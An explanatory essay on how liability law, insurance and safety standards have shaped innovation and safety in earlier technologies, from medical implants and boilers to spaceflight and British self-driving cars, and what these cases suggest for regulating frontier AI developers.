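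In 2017 the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reported that when American states made it harder to sue doctors, medical device patents fell compared with states that hadn't changed their laws. Doctors who fear lawsuits probably want equipment that prevents injuries, which gives companies a reason to invent it.

Actual lawsuits have a different effect from the fear of them. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new devices of that type. Their rivals also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and there was no sign that companies filed fewer patents or cut back on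 other types of device. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, judging partly by reports of deaths and injuries.

For AI, this suggests that many lawsuits over diagnostic software, for example, would delay new diagnostic software without stopping research elsewhere. But seven years is a long delay in a field where developers replace their models within months. The slowdown might also spread beyond one category if the lawsuits concerned a general-purpose model that businesses use for many tasks.

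### DuPont and the five-cent material

Liability did much more damage to research on medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, bought material from the chemical company DuPont, using about five cents' worth in each joint. DuPont's total revenue from the jaw joints was a few thousand dollars. Some of the joints broke up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont instead. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

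DuPont stopped supplying makers of any permanent implant. So did several other large suppliers, which had also seen a wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, rather than a general loss of confidence in implants.

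Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the harm from any injuries the devices would have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

Their model explains why DuPont left the market instead of raising its prices. Suppose the amounts that customers would pay for a unit of material are spread evenly between zero and $1, and the supplier expects lawsuits to cost it l for each unit it sells. If the material costs almost nothing to make, the supplier's best price is

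p = (1 + l) / 2

When l is 20 cents, the price rises from 50 to 60 cents and some customers drop out. When l is more than $1, the supplier would lose money at any price a customer would pay, so it stops selling.

Frontier developers also sell one product to thousands of businesses. Suppose a start-up pays $20,000 a year for access to a model and uses it to suggest drug doses. If this use exposes the developer to a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 million award, its expected damages are $50,000 a year, more than the start-up pays, so it will refuse to serve the start-up or charge it far more. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill could have this effect, because a victim could collect the whole award from the developer if the start-up went bankrupt. The institute's catastrophic harm bill would rarely apply to such a customer.

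However, DuPont had no part in designing the jaw joints, whereas an AI developer can train its model to be more careful about drug doses. A complete exemption like the one in 1998 would remove much of the developer's reason to do so. Uncertainty also caused much of the damage, since suppliers withdrew because of lawsuits that DuPont later won. This supports settling liability early, as long as the law clearly defines which harms a developer has to pay for.

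### Vaccines and small aircraft

Lawsuits also drove vaccine makers out of the American market. By the end of 1984 only one company was still distributing the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses. Congress then created the vaccine compensation programme. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold after three policies that favoured existing vaccines. One was the compensation programme, but the other two increased demand directly, so the rise is weak evidence of what liability alone does. The shortage suggests that a product with few makers can nearly disappear before legislators react.

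Small aircraft are a more disputed case. American manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Pilots kept flying old planes instead, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Businesses might similarly keep using old AI models with weak safeguards if liability delayed better ones.

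Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) gives good reasons to doubt that lawsuits caused most of the fall in plane sales. Sales began to drop sharply in 1980, after oil prices rose and several years before liability insurance became expensive. Spending on private boats fell by 66% between 1979 and 1982, so people were buying fewer expensive, fuel-hungry luxuries in general. Tax changes had also made new planes less attractive, and there were plenty of cheap used ones.

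The industry's own figures for insurance costs per new plane exaggerate the problem too. A manufacturer's insurance covers every plane still flying, so if sales fall by 90%, the cost per new plane rises about tenfold even if nobody files an extra lawsuit. An AI developer can keep old products from staying in use by switching off old models, unless it has published their weights.

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in safety at that age probably comes from owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) tracked a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Once people could no longer sue over a plane, they flew it less often, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. In the published version of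 the study, the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Pilots responded even though a crash could kill them, which suggests that moral hazard among customers is a real danger. A business that lets an AI agent make payments may supervise it less closely if the developer will pay for any mistake. Courts can limit this by reducing the award when the customer was careless too. The study doesn't cover liability's effect on the design of new planes, so it can't show whether manufacturers' liability made flying safer or more dangerous overall. It also provides little evidence about bystanders such as Hugging Face, which had no control over OpenAI's test.

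### Records and safeguards designed for court

Lawsuits can discourage a company from fixing a problem as well as from looking for it. Galasso and Luo explain that a new design may serve as evidence that the old one was defective. American states differ on whether a jury can hear such evidence, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An AI developer might therefore delay a better safeguard, or introduce it without recording why.

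Public records of accidents can also affect who gets sued. Between 1999 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration kept some accident reports for about 100 types of device in a database it didn't disclose. Galasso and Luo found that whether reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits, presumably because lawyers use them to find cases. A public database of AI incidents would therefore give developers another reason to report as little as possible.

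The product liability bill's rule on missing records should help with logs that computers write automatically, but it won't do much about engineers who have learned to raise concerns only in person.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers trying to limit AI companies' liability might demand "symbolic safeguards" that don't make the systems any safer. In the running example, a $10 billion accident has a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose a court would find the developer negligent in 60% of cases. The developer can spend $50 million a year on an elaborate approval procedure that prevents no accidents but cuts its chance of losing in court to 25%. Or it can spend the same on better containment, which halves the chance of an accident but is hard to explain to a jury.

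| | Chance of accident | Chance of losing a negligence case | Cost plus expected damages under negligence | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 60% | $120 million | $200 million |
| Approval procedure | 2% | 25% | $100 million | $250 million |
| Better containment | 1% | 60% | $110 million | $150 million |

Under negligence, the developer chooses the approval procedure. Containment would then save it only another $25 million, so it doesn't buy both. Under strict liability, it chooses containment because looking careful no longer reduces what it owes. But strict liability still leaves an incentive to keep poor records, since a victim has to prove that the model caused the harm.

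Negligence rules may also favour familiar precautions over better ones. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A developer that expects courts to do the same has a reason to copy its rivals' safeguards instead of inventing its own.

### Passing the risk to customers

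A developer can also respond to liability by writing a contract that leaves most of the loss with the customer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $60,000 in that period and lost $2 million because of a faulty agent could recover at most 3% of its loss. OpenAI and some of its rivals make an exception by protecting customers against intellectual property claims.

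There is a reasonable case for letting developers limit their liability to customers. OpenAI may not know whether a customer is using its model to write newsletters or run a payroll, and without a limit it would have to charge both customers for some of the payroll's risk. The customer knows how it is using the model, can supervise it, and can buy its own insurance if its insurer hasn't excluded AI. But this assumes that customers can bargain or go elsewhere. CSIS says that even large companies routinely accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers. Small businesses have even less choice and are less able to absorb the loss.

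These limits don't bind bystanders. The Future of Life Institute's bills would void clauses that make customers cover a developer's own liability, but they may not affect limits on what the developer owes its customers.

Liability may also favour companies that can insure themselves. The largest technology companies can use captives, which are insurers they own, while a start-up depends on the small specialist policies now on sale. A hospital that wants its supplier to be able to pay a $200 million claim will probably choose one of the large companies.

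A careless start-up with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes can undercut a careful large company. Compulsory insurance would reduce that advantage. It might also drive out some small companies, but Texas's bond requirement for oil producers suggests that the public doesn't necessarily lose when that happens.

### The case that insurance speeds adoption

CSIS argues that clear standards and available insurance would make businesses adopt AI sooner. Businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant cover. CSIS compares AI with shipping. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, which made the journey too great a financial risk for shipowners.

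Missiles also gave ships a good reason to stay away, and nearly all major oil ports require ships to carry liability insurance. No similar rule stops an uninsured company from using a chatbot. CSIS itself calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted technology in history, and it spread with hardly any insurance written for it. Ordinary policies may have helped by covering AI without mentioning it, so the spread of AI exclusions will be a better test of whether adoption depends on insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of buyers said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit AI cover, but their answers didn't commit them to buying it.

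China is using insurance to promote new technology. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance". CSIS reports that the guidelines prioritise AI alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The guidelines also call for specialised policies supported by a national system of reserves, with pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. The state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims that AI-generated content has infringed intellectual property or damaged someone's reputation. China Daily's *China advances push for sectoral insurance pools* (2026) reported in August that the country was also exploring insurance pools for cutting-edge technologies.

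Chinese premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry. That growth came before the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that they worked, and higher insurance sales don't necessarily mean that companies are using more AI. The effect on safety depends on how insurers set premiums. If state support lets careful and careless companies pay the same premium, as petrol stations did under Michigan's old fund for leaking tanks, China could adopt AI faster and have more accidents.

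### When to release a technology whose harms are unknown

How much delay is worthwhile depends partly on how people learn about the dangers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, which is a reason to wait. Joshua Gans assumes that they learn by using the technology, which can justify adopting it faster if they can stop later. Gans's assumption suits a chatbot's everyday mistakes much better than it suits a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model wouldn't undo the attack.

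In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer who can test a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. Suppose a model is worth $120 million a year and has a one-in-five chance of containing a hidden flaw. The flaw would give it a 10% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Without the flaw, it is safe. The overall chance of damage in the first year is 2%, so a full release would cause $200 million of expected harm that year, $80 million more than the model is worth over the same period.

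If harm is proportional to the number of users, releasing the model to 1% of them would have an expected net cost of $0.8 million. If this limited release is enough to reveal the flaw, the developer can withdraw a dangerous model and release a safe one, which is worth $120 million a year from then on.

A developer that must pay for all the harm and agrees with these odds will run the test. But a developer that puts the chance of a flaw at one in 50 expects to pay only $20 million in damages and to make $100 million by releasing the model to everyone immediately, so it skips the test. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability for actual harm fails in this way whenever developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. In their model, the best policy is for a regulator to require a test when the risk is high and use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. The regulator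 doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), was more favorable to liability. In its model, requiring tests or official approval was not enough, but mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. The case for liability in economic theory therefore varies, and much depends on whether developers underestimate the danger.

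The 2026 model also offers some support for compulsory insurance. It includes a tax that developers pay in advance, based on the harm society expects, much like a risk-based premium. In the example, a full release would cost the developer $200 million in tax, so even an optimistic developer would test first. Guerreiro and colleagues object that a perfect tax must also correct for the developer's private beliefs, which the developer could lie about. But if the developer suffers none of the harm, their formulas imply that this correction affects only the size of the test. An accurate premium could therefore achieve most of what a perfect tax would, if an insurer knew enough to set one.

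Their model fits some frontier risks badly because it assumes that harm grows with the number of users. Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, for example. The model also evaluates outcomes using society's estimate of the risk, which could be wrong. An overcautious regulator would keep good AI models off the market, whereas liability would let a developer with a more accurate estimate of the risk release them.

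Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026. A legal requirement would matter more for developers that see less danger than Anthropic did.

Chen and colleagues separate ordinary accidents from extreme ones in a model of AI products that can harm third parties. For ordinary accidents, making developers pay more than the actual harm can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research. Weil wants a similar effect from punitive damages. But liability can't produce the best outcome when developers could do research aimed specifically at preventing extreme harm. Rules that limit the danger directly may work better in that case.

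## What happened when one came before the other

Governments introduced liability rules first for some earlier technologies and safety rules first for others. The table gives the years of each technology's first special liability or insurance rule and its first binding safety standard. Most of the dates are the years of statutes. Factory boilers and electrical goods are exceptions, because private insurers began checking them before any law required owners to buy cover.

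| Technology | Liability or insurance | Safety standard | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, United States | 1838: courts must treat an explosion as evidence of negligence | 1838: compulsory inspection, in the same act | 0 |
| Factory boilers, United States | 1866: first specialist insurer | 1907: Massachusetts law on boiler construction | 41, insurance first |
| Electrical goods, United States | 1894: fire insurers' testing bureau | 1971: federal workplace rules, though many cities acted much earlier | 77, insurance first |
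| Factories, Britain | 1880: Employers' Liability Act | 1844: Factory Act, on fencing machinery | 36, standards first |
| Factories, Massachusetts | 1887: employers' liability act | 1877: factory inspection act | 10, standards first |
| Cars, Britain | 1930: compulsory insurance | 1896: speed limit and rules on brakes | 34, standards first |
| Cars, United States | 1927: compulsory insurance in Massachusetts | 1967: first federal standards for vehicles | 40, insurance first |
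| Nuclear power, United States | 1957: Price-Anderson Act | 1954: Atomic Energy Act, on licensing reactors | 3, standards first |
| Commercial human spaceflight, United States | 1984: compulsory insurance for harm to outsiders | No general standard for the safety of people on board | 42 so far, insurance first |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | 2018: insurers must pay for crashes | 2024: act on authorisation, not yet fully in force | 6, liability first |

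Liability or insurance came first in five rows and standards in four. But some rows depend on what counts as a standard. If rules for drivers count, standards came first for American cars too, because Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901. Some American cities and states inspected factory boilers long before 1907. The 42-year figure for spaceflight is misleading, because private companies had no passengers to protect for the first two decades.

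The table leaves out technologies that failed early. If an expensive insurance requirement or a badly written standard had stopped the development of a promising machine in 1890, few people would have kept records of it. The technologies that survived lasted long enough to be covered by both kinds of rule, so either order appears to have worked.

The cases also usually differed in more than the order of their rules. Britain's 1844 rules on machinery came out of a fight over working hours for women and children, whereas the American government licensed reactors early because it had developed the technology itself and kept much of it secret. The table therefore can't show which order saved more lives. The individual histories can help show whether the early rule produced the knowledge or political pressure for the later one, or made people think the later one was unnecessary.

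### Boilers

In 1838 Congress introduced both a liability rule and a safety rule for American steamboats. If a boiler exploded, the owner had to prove that carelessness wasn't the cause. Owners also had to have their boilers inspected, but they paid the inspectors' fees, and Congress didn't say what a boiler had to withstand. Boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress added pressure tests, licences for engineers and a proper federal inspection service. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) describes a sharp fall in deaths over the next few years. Making it easier for victims to sue seems to have done less to reduce deaths than giving competent inspectors a specific test to apply.

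On land, private inspection came first. In the 1850s, mill owners and engineers in Manchester set up an association to inspect factory boilers, and a local company soon began selling insurance along with inspections. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to Connecticut in 1866. A year earlier, the steamboat *Sultana* had exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, although a federal inspector had approved its boilers that month.

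Hartford's engineers examined customers' boilers and told the owners what to repair. The company also published lists of boiler explosions around the country, whether or not it had insured the boilers. These lists were a private version of the incident database that CSIS recommends for AI.

Weil counts boiler inspection among insurers' successes, but what insurers had learned became a state code only after about 40 years and a disaster. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Two years later Massachusetts created a board to write rules for building and running boilers, and reserved one of its five seats for the insurance industry. Other states started writing different rules, which caused trouble for manufacturers who sold boilers nationwide. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers therefore formed a committee, which included an insurance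 engineer, to draft a model code. The society adopted the code in 1914, and states could then make it law.

Insurers helped supply the knowledge for the boiler code, while much of the pressure to adopt it came from the explosion and the manufacturers. Private inspection may have delayed the law, because factory owners who worried about explosions could already hire someone to check their boilers. If an owner didn't want to pay for an inspection, the workers and neighbours couldn't arrange one themselves.

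Britain introduced incident reporting for boilers between insurance and compulsory safety standards. The Boiler Explosions Act 1882 made owners report explosions to the government, which then investigated them. A 1901 act made regular examinations of factory boilers compulsory. This is roughly the order that Schwarcz and Wolff recommend for AI, but the compulsory examinations came 19 years after the reporting requirement.

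### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

The testing bureau that fire insurers backed in 1894, later Underwriters Laboratories (UL), led more directly to binding rules. The United States had several conflicting electrical wiring codes by then, and insurers, engineers and manufacturers combined them into the National Electrical Code in 1897. UL tested products for safety, and the code set rules for installing them.

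Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it later took over the electrical code. CSIS explains that the association's codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and use the grades to set prices. A town that neglects building inspections can raise its residents' premiums.

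This gave towns a reason to hire inspectors. It may have weakened the demand for federal rules, but that didn't necessarily make people less safe, since local governments were already enforcing the code. In 1971 the new federal workplace safety agency used the same code for its own rules instead of writing a new one.

Early boiler and fire insurers mainly covered damage to their customers' own property, so they had to pay after an explosion or a fire even if nobody sued. This gave them an important advantage over anyone insuring AI developers against lawsuits. The history of boilers and wiring is therefore better evidence for putting insurance before standards than for putting liability first.

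### Airbags

Besides supplying knowledge, American car insurers went to court to save a safety standard. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts within a few years. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, before it took effect. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't given an adequate reason for cancelling the order. The government issued a new rule the following year, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s.

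Trout uses airbags as an example of insurers trying out a precaution before the government requires it. Insurers had a good reason to want a federal rule, because their customers were drivers but carmakers decided whether to install airbags. A discount on premiums could encourage installation only indirectly. An AI insurer's customer would be the developer itself, so the insurer could require a precaution in the policy. It would have less need to lobby for a law, unless rival insurers were winning customers by not requiring the precaution.

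The airbag case also depended on an existing regulator. Congress had given the government power over car design in 1966, and State Farm was defending a rule that officials had written. If insurance had been the only form of oversight, State Farm would have had no decision to challenge.

Insurers might instead lobby to limit their customers' liability, which would reduce their own costs. Trout gives three reasons to worry less about this. Lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American laws restricting lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence on them. That study is only modest reassurance about AI, because a single insurer covering five frontier developers would have a much stronger interest in one narrow law than the whole industry had in general limits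 on lawsuits.

British motor insurance supports Trout's point about awards. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, the legal scholar James Goudkamp describes how judges demanded more care from drivers after insurance became compulsory in 1930, partly because they knew an insurer would pay. In 1971 a court held that even a learner must drive as well as a competent motorist. Drivers are now almost strictly liable, although Parliament never passed a law to make them so. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could similarly lead courts to demand more care from them.

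### Factories and reactors, where standards came first

A safety standard can also lead to liability. Britain's Factory Act of 1844 required mill owners to fence dangerous machinery and report accidents, so officials had decades of records before Parliament widened employers' liability in 1880. In 1898 the Court of Appeal allowed a boy injured by unfenced machinery to sue his employer for breaking the fencing rule. He didn't have to prove negligence, because the standard already specified what the employer should have done.

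The nuclear companies that the government wanted to regulate pressed for liability rules. They could apply for licences from 1954 but wouldn't build plants without the Price-Anderson Act, which protected operators as well as victims.

### Commercial spaceflight

The United States has required private launch companies to insure against harm to outsiders since the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now decides how much cover each launch needs. It looks for the largest loss to outsiders, L, that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening:

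P(loss ≥ L) = 1 / 10,000,000

The law caps the requirement at $500 million, or less if insurers won't sell that much at a reasonable price. To work out L, officials must consider how the rocket could fail, where the pieces would land and who lives there. The insurance rule gave a public agency a reason to learn about the risks, instead of leaving all that work to insurers. But the FAA also licenses launches and limits the danger to people on the ground, so it would have needed much of this knowledge anyway.

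The same formula would be much harder to use for AI. The developer in the running example has a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so L would be at least $10 billion, far more than any insurer is likely to offer.

The law treats people on board differently. In 2004 Congress restricted the FAA from regulating a spacecraft's design or operation to protect them. The main exception is for a design or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone in flight, or come close to doing so. The FAA did issue a few rules in 2006, such as a requirement for breathable air. Companies must also warn passengers in writing that the government hasn't certified the craft as safe. Congress meant the restriction to last eight years while the industry gained experience, but has extended it several times, most recently in 2024, to January 2028.

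The industry gained that experience slowly. In 2014 the co-pilot of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo unlocked part of the tail too early during a test flight, and the craft broke up, killing him. Federal investigators found that the builder hadn't protected the craft against a single human mistake of that kind. They asked the FAA to keep working on a database where companies could voluntarily share lessons from accidents. RAND's *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023) advised letting the restriction expire, but Congress extended it.

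The compulsory insurance did little to fill this gap because it covers harm to outsiders, not passengers. An insurer that won't have to pay for a passenger's death has no reason to study the cabin. Passengers also have to sign waivers that make it harder for their families to sue. The same could happen with AI if a government required insurance only for a short list of catastrophes. Insurers might learn a great deal about those catastrophes but nothing about the accidents they didn't have to cover.

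Space passengers choose to take the risk, and most of them are rich or work for the company. Congress might have acted sooner if the risk had been to people who never agreed to it, as it was at Hugging Face.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain deliberately settled who pays for self-driving car crashes before it set safety standards. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for injuries and most property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

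If a self-driving car causes £80,000 of harm to a cyclist who was a quarter to blame, the insurer pays £60,000. It can then argue with the manufacturer about whether the software was defective, but the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Goudkamp notes that product liability claims in Britain are expensive and seldom succeed, and that the manufacturer may be in another country.

When Parliament passed the act, no car on sale in Britain was automated enough for it to apply. The part on liability has only eight sections. It sets no technical standards and doesn't say what data a car must record or share with insurers, who might need it to prove whether the car or the person was driving. Goudkamp called this a "wait and see" approach and warned that the act could be out of date by the time self-driving cars arrived.

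The liability rule also depended on a judgment about safety. It applies only to cars on an official list, and the transport secretary can list a car only if it seems capable of driving itself safely in at least some situations. The rule has been in force since April 2021, but the list was still empty in June 2026, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). Nobody can make a claim under the act until a car is listed.

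As a result, policymakers learned almost nothing from the early liability rule. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, decided against simplifying the act's confusing provisions on victims who are partly to blame. According to Goudkamp, one reason was "the absence of any experience" of how the act worked in real cases. By contrast, AI developers' models already cause accidents, so a liability law could lead to cases straight away if victims sued.

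The safety law, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, came six years later. It lets the transport secretary authorise cars to drive themselves, but only after a statement of safety principles takes effect. The principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act also provides for officials to monitor the cars on the road and investigate accidents.

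Most of this wasn't yet in place by late 2026. The government published draft safety principles in June and took comments until September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2026) announced that it plans to put a final version to Parliament in 2027. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) expects the act to come fully into force from late 2027. The government had also asked for advice on data, cyber security and accident investigations, but hadn't yet responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

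In the meantime, a pilot scheme has let companies apply since 15 May 2026 to carry passengers without a driver. They need a permit, and Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* explains that their cars must also be on the 2018 act's list. By early September no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London, according to The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

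Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September under the ordinary rules for private hire cars. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that a licensed driver was still on board for every trip.

Neither of the laws Britain wrote for self-driving cars covers its first public robotaxi trips. The 2018 act covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor, so it doesn't help a pedestrian hit by one of these robotaxis. If the software made a mistake too quickly for the driver to correct, the pedestrian might have no claim against the driver either. Goudkamp criticised this gap before the service existed.

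Settling liability early doesn't seem to have reduced the demand for standards. The Law Commissions spent four years on the review behind the 2024 act and finished in January 2022, so they must have started at about the time Parliament was passing the liability law. The government was probably working on both liability and standards, and dealt with liability first because it was easier.

Much of the evidence for the safety principles came from abroad. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research on Waymo's driverless cars in the United States, including a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. American insurance records thus helped Britain judge whether the technology was safe enough to allow. But Waymo supplied data for the study, and the London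 Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) expresses doubt that American results will hold on London's more complicated roads.

### Private oversight and public expertise

These cases are also relevant to the fear that private oversight gives governments less reason to build their own expertise. CSIS raises the related worry that insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider anything beyond their own losses. It replies that the alternative has often been a law that never passed or was out of date by the time it did. Its main example is cybersecurity, where it says insurers were the only regulator that moved as fast as the technology. But those insurers never learned to verify their customers' security.

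The older cases give limited support to the fear that starting with insurance holds back public rules. Private inspection of American boilers may have delayed public rules, but it didn't prevent them. States now set the rules and license the inspectors, many of whom work for insurers. Fire insurers rewarded towns for enforcing their codes. In both cases, though, governments came to rely on private bodies to write the technical details, and still do.

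Britain's liability law required so little expertise from officials that they could leave its list of self-driving cars empty for years. They had to learn much more once they began deciding which cars to authorise. The driving test agency, for example, has helped adapt its method of assessing human drivers into a test for self-driving cars. If AI follows the same pattern, a liability law would do little to build expertise in government, while even a modest system for approving models would force officials to start learning.

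Trout suggests that governments and private companies could collect accident data together. Legislators who start with compulsory insurance could do this by requiring insurers to give a public agency their inspection reports and claims records from the first year. Otherwise, a few private companies would own those records and might not want to share them when the government wrote its own rules.
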